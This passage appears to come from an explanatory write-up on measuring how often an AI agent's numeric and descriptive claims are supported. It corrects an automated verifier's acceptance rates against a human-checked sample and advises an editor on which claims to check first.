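| Corrected support rate | 77% (± 4) | 69% (± 7) |
| Contradicted, corrected | 14% | 7% |
| Unverifiable, corrected | 9% | 24% |
| Supported, of settled claims | 85% | 91% |
| Verifier's true acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Verifier's false acceptance rate | 13% | 47% |
| Claims in the human-checked sample | 150 | 90 |
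| High-consequence claims, all checked by people | 40 (3 contradicted, 2 unverifiable) | 25 (1 contradicted, 7 unverifiable) |

The correction puts descriptive claims below numeric ones instead of above them, but a pooled score would barely change, from 77% to 76%. The corrected gap of eight points is about as large as its margin of error, so the evaluators shouldn't report that the agent is worse at descriptive claims. They do have good evidence that the verifier is more lenient with descriptive claims.

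The breakdown is also more useful to an editor than the pooled score. Numeric claims are contradicted twice as often as descriptive ones, so the editor should compare them with the original records. Descriptive claims more often lack evidence, so the editor should look for better sources or weaken the wording. The editor should start with the list of high-consequence failures, since it contains the four errors most likely to harm someone.

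Checking 240 claims by hand takes a lot of work, but the evaluators may not have to repeat all of it for the next set of reports. They should reuse the acceptance rates but not the figure of 41 in 50, because the share of accepted claims that deserve acceptance changes with the quality of the reports. For example, if the verifier accepts 85% of the new descriptive claims, the correction formula gives a true rate of (0.85 − 0.47) / (0.95 − 0.47), or 79%. This assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates on the new claims. A small new sample of each kind can reveal a large change in those rates, and a new agent or template is a good reason to draw a full sample again.
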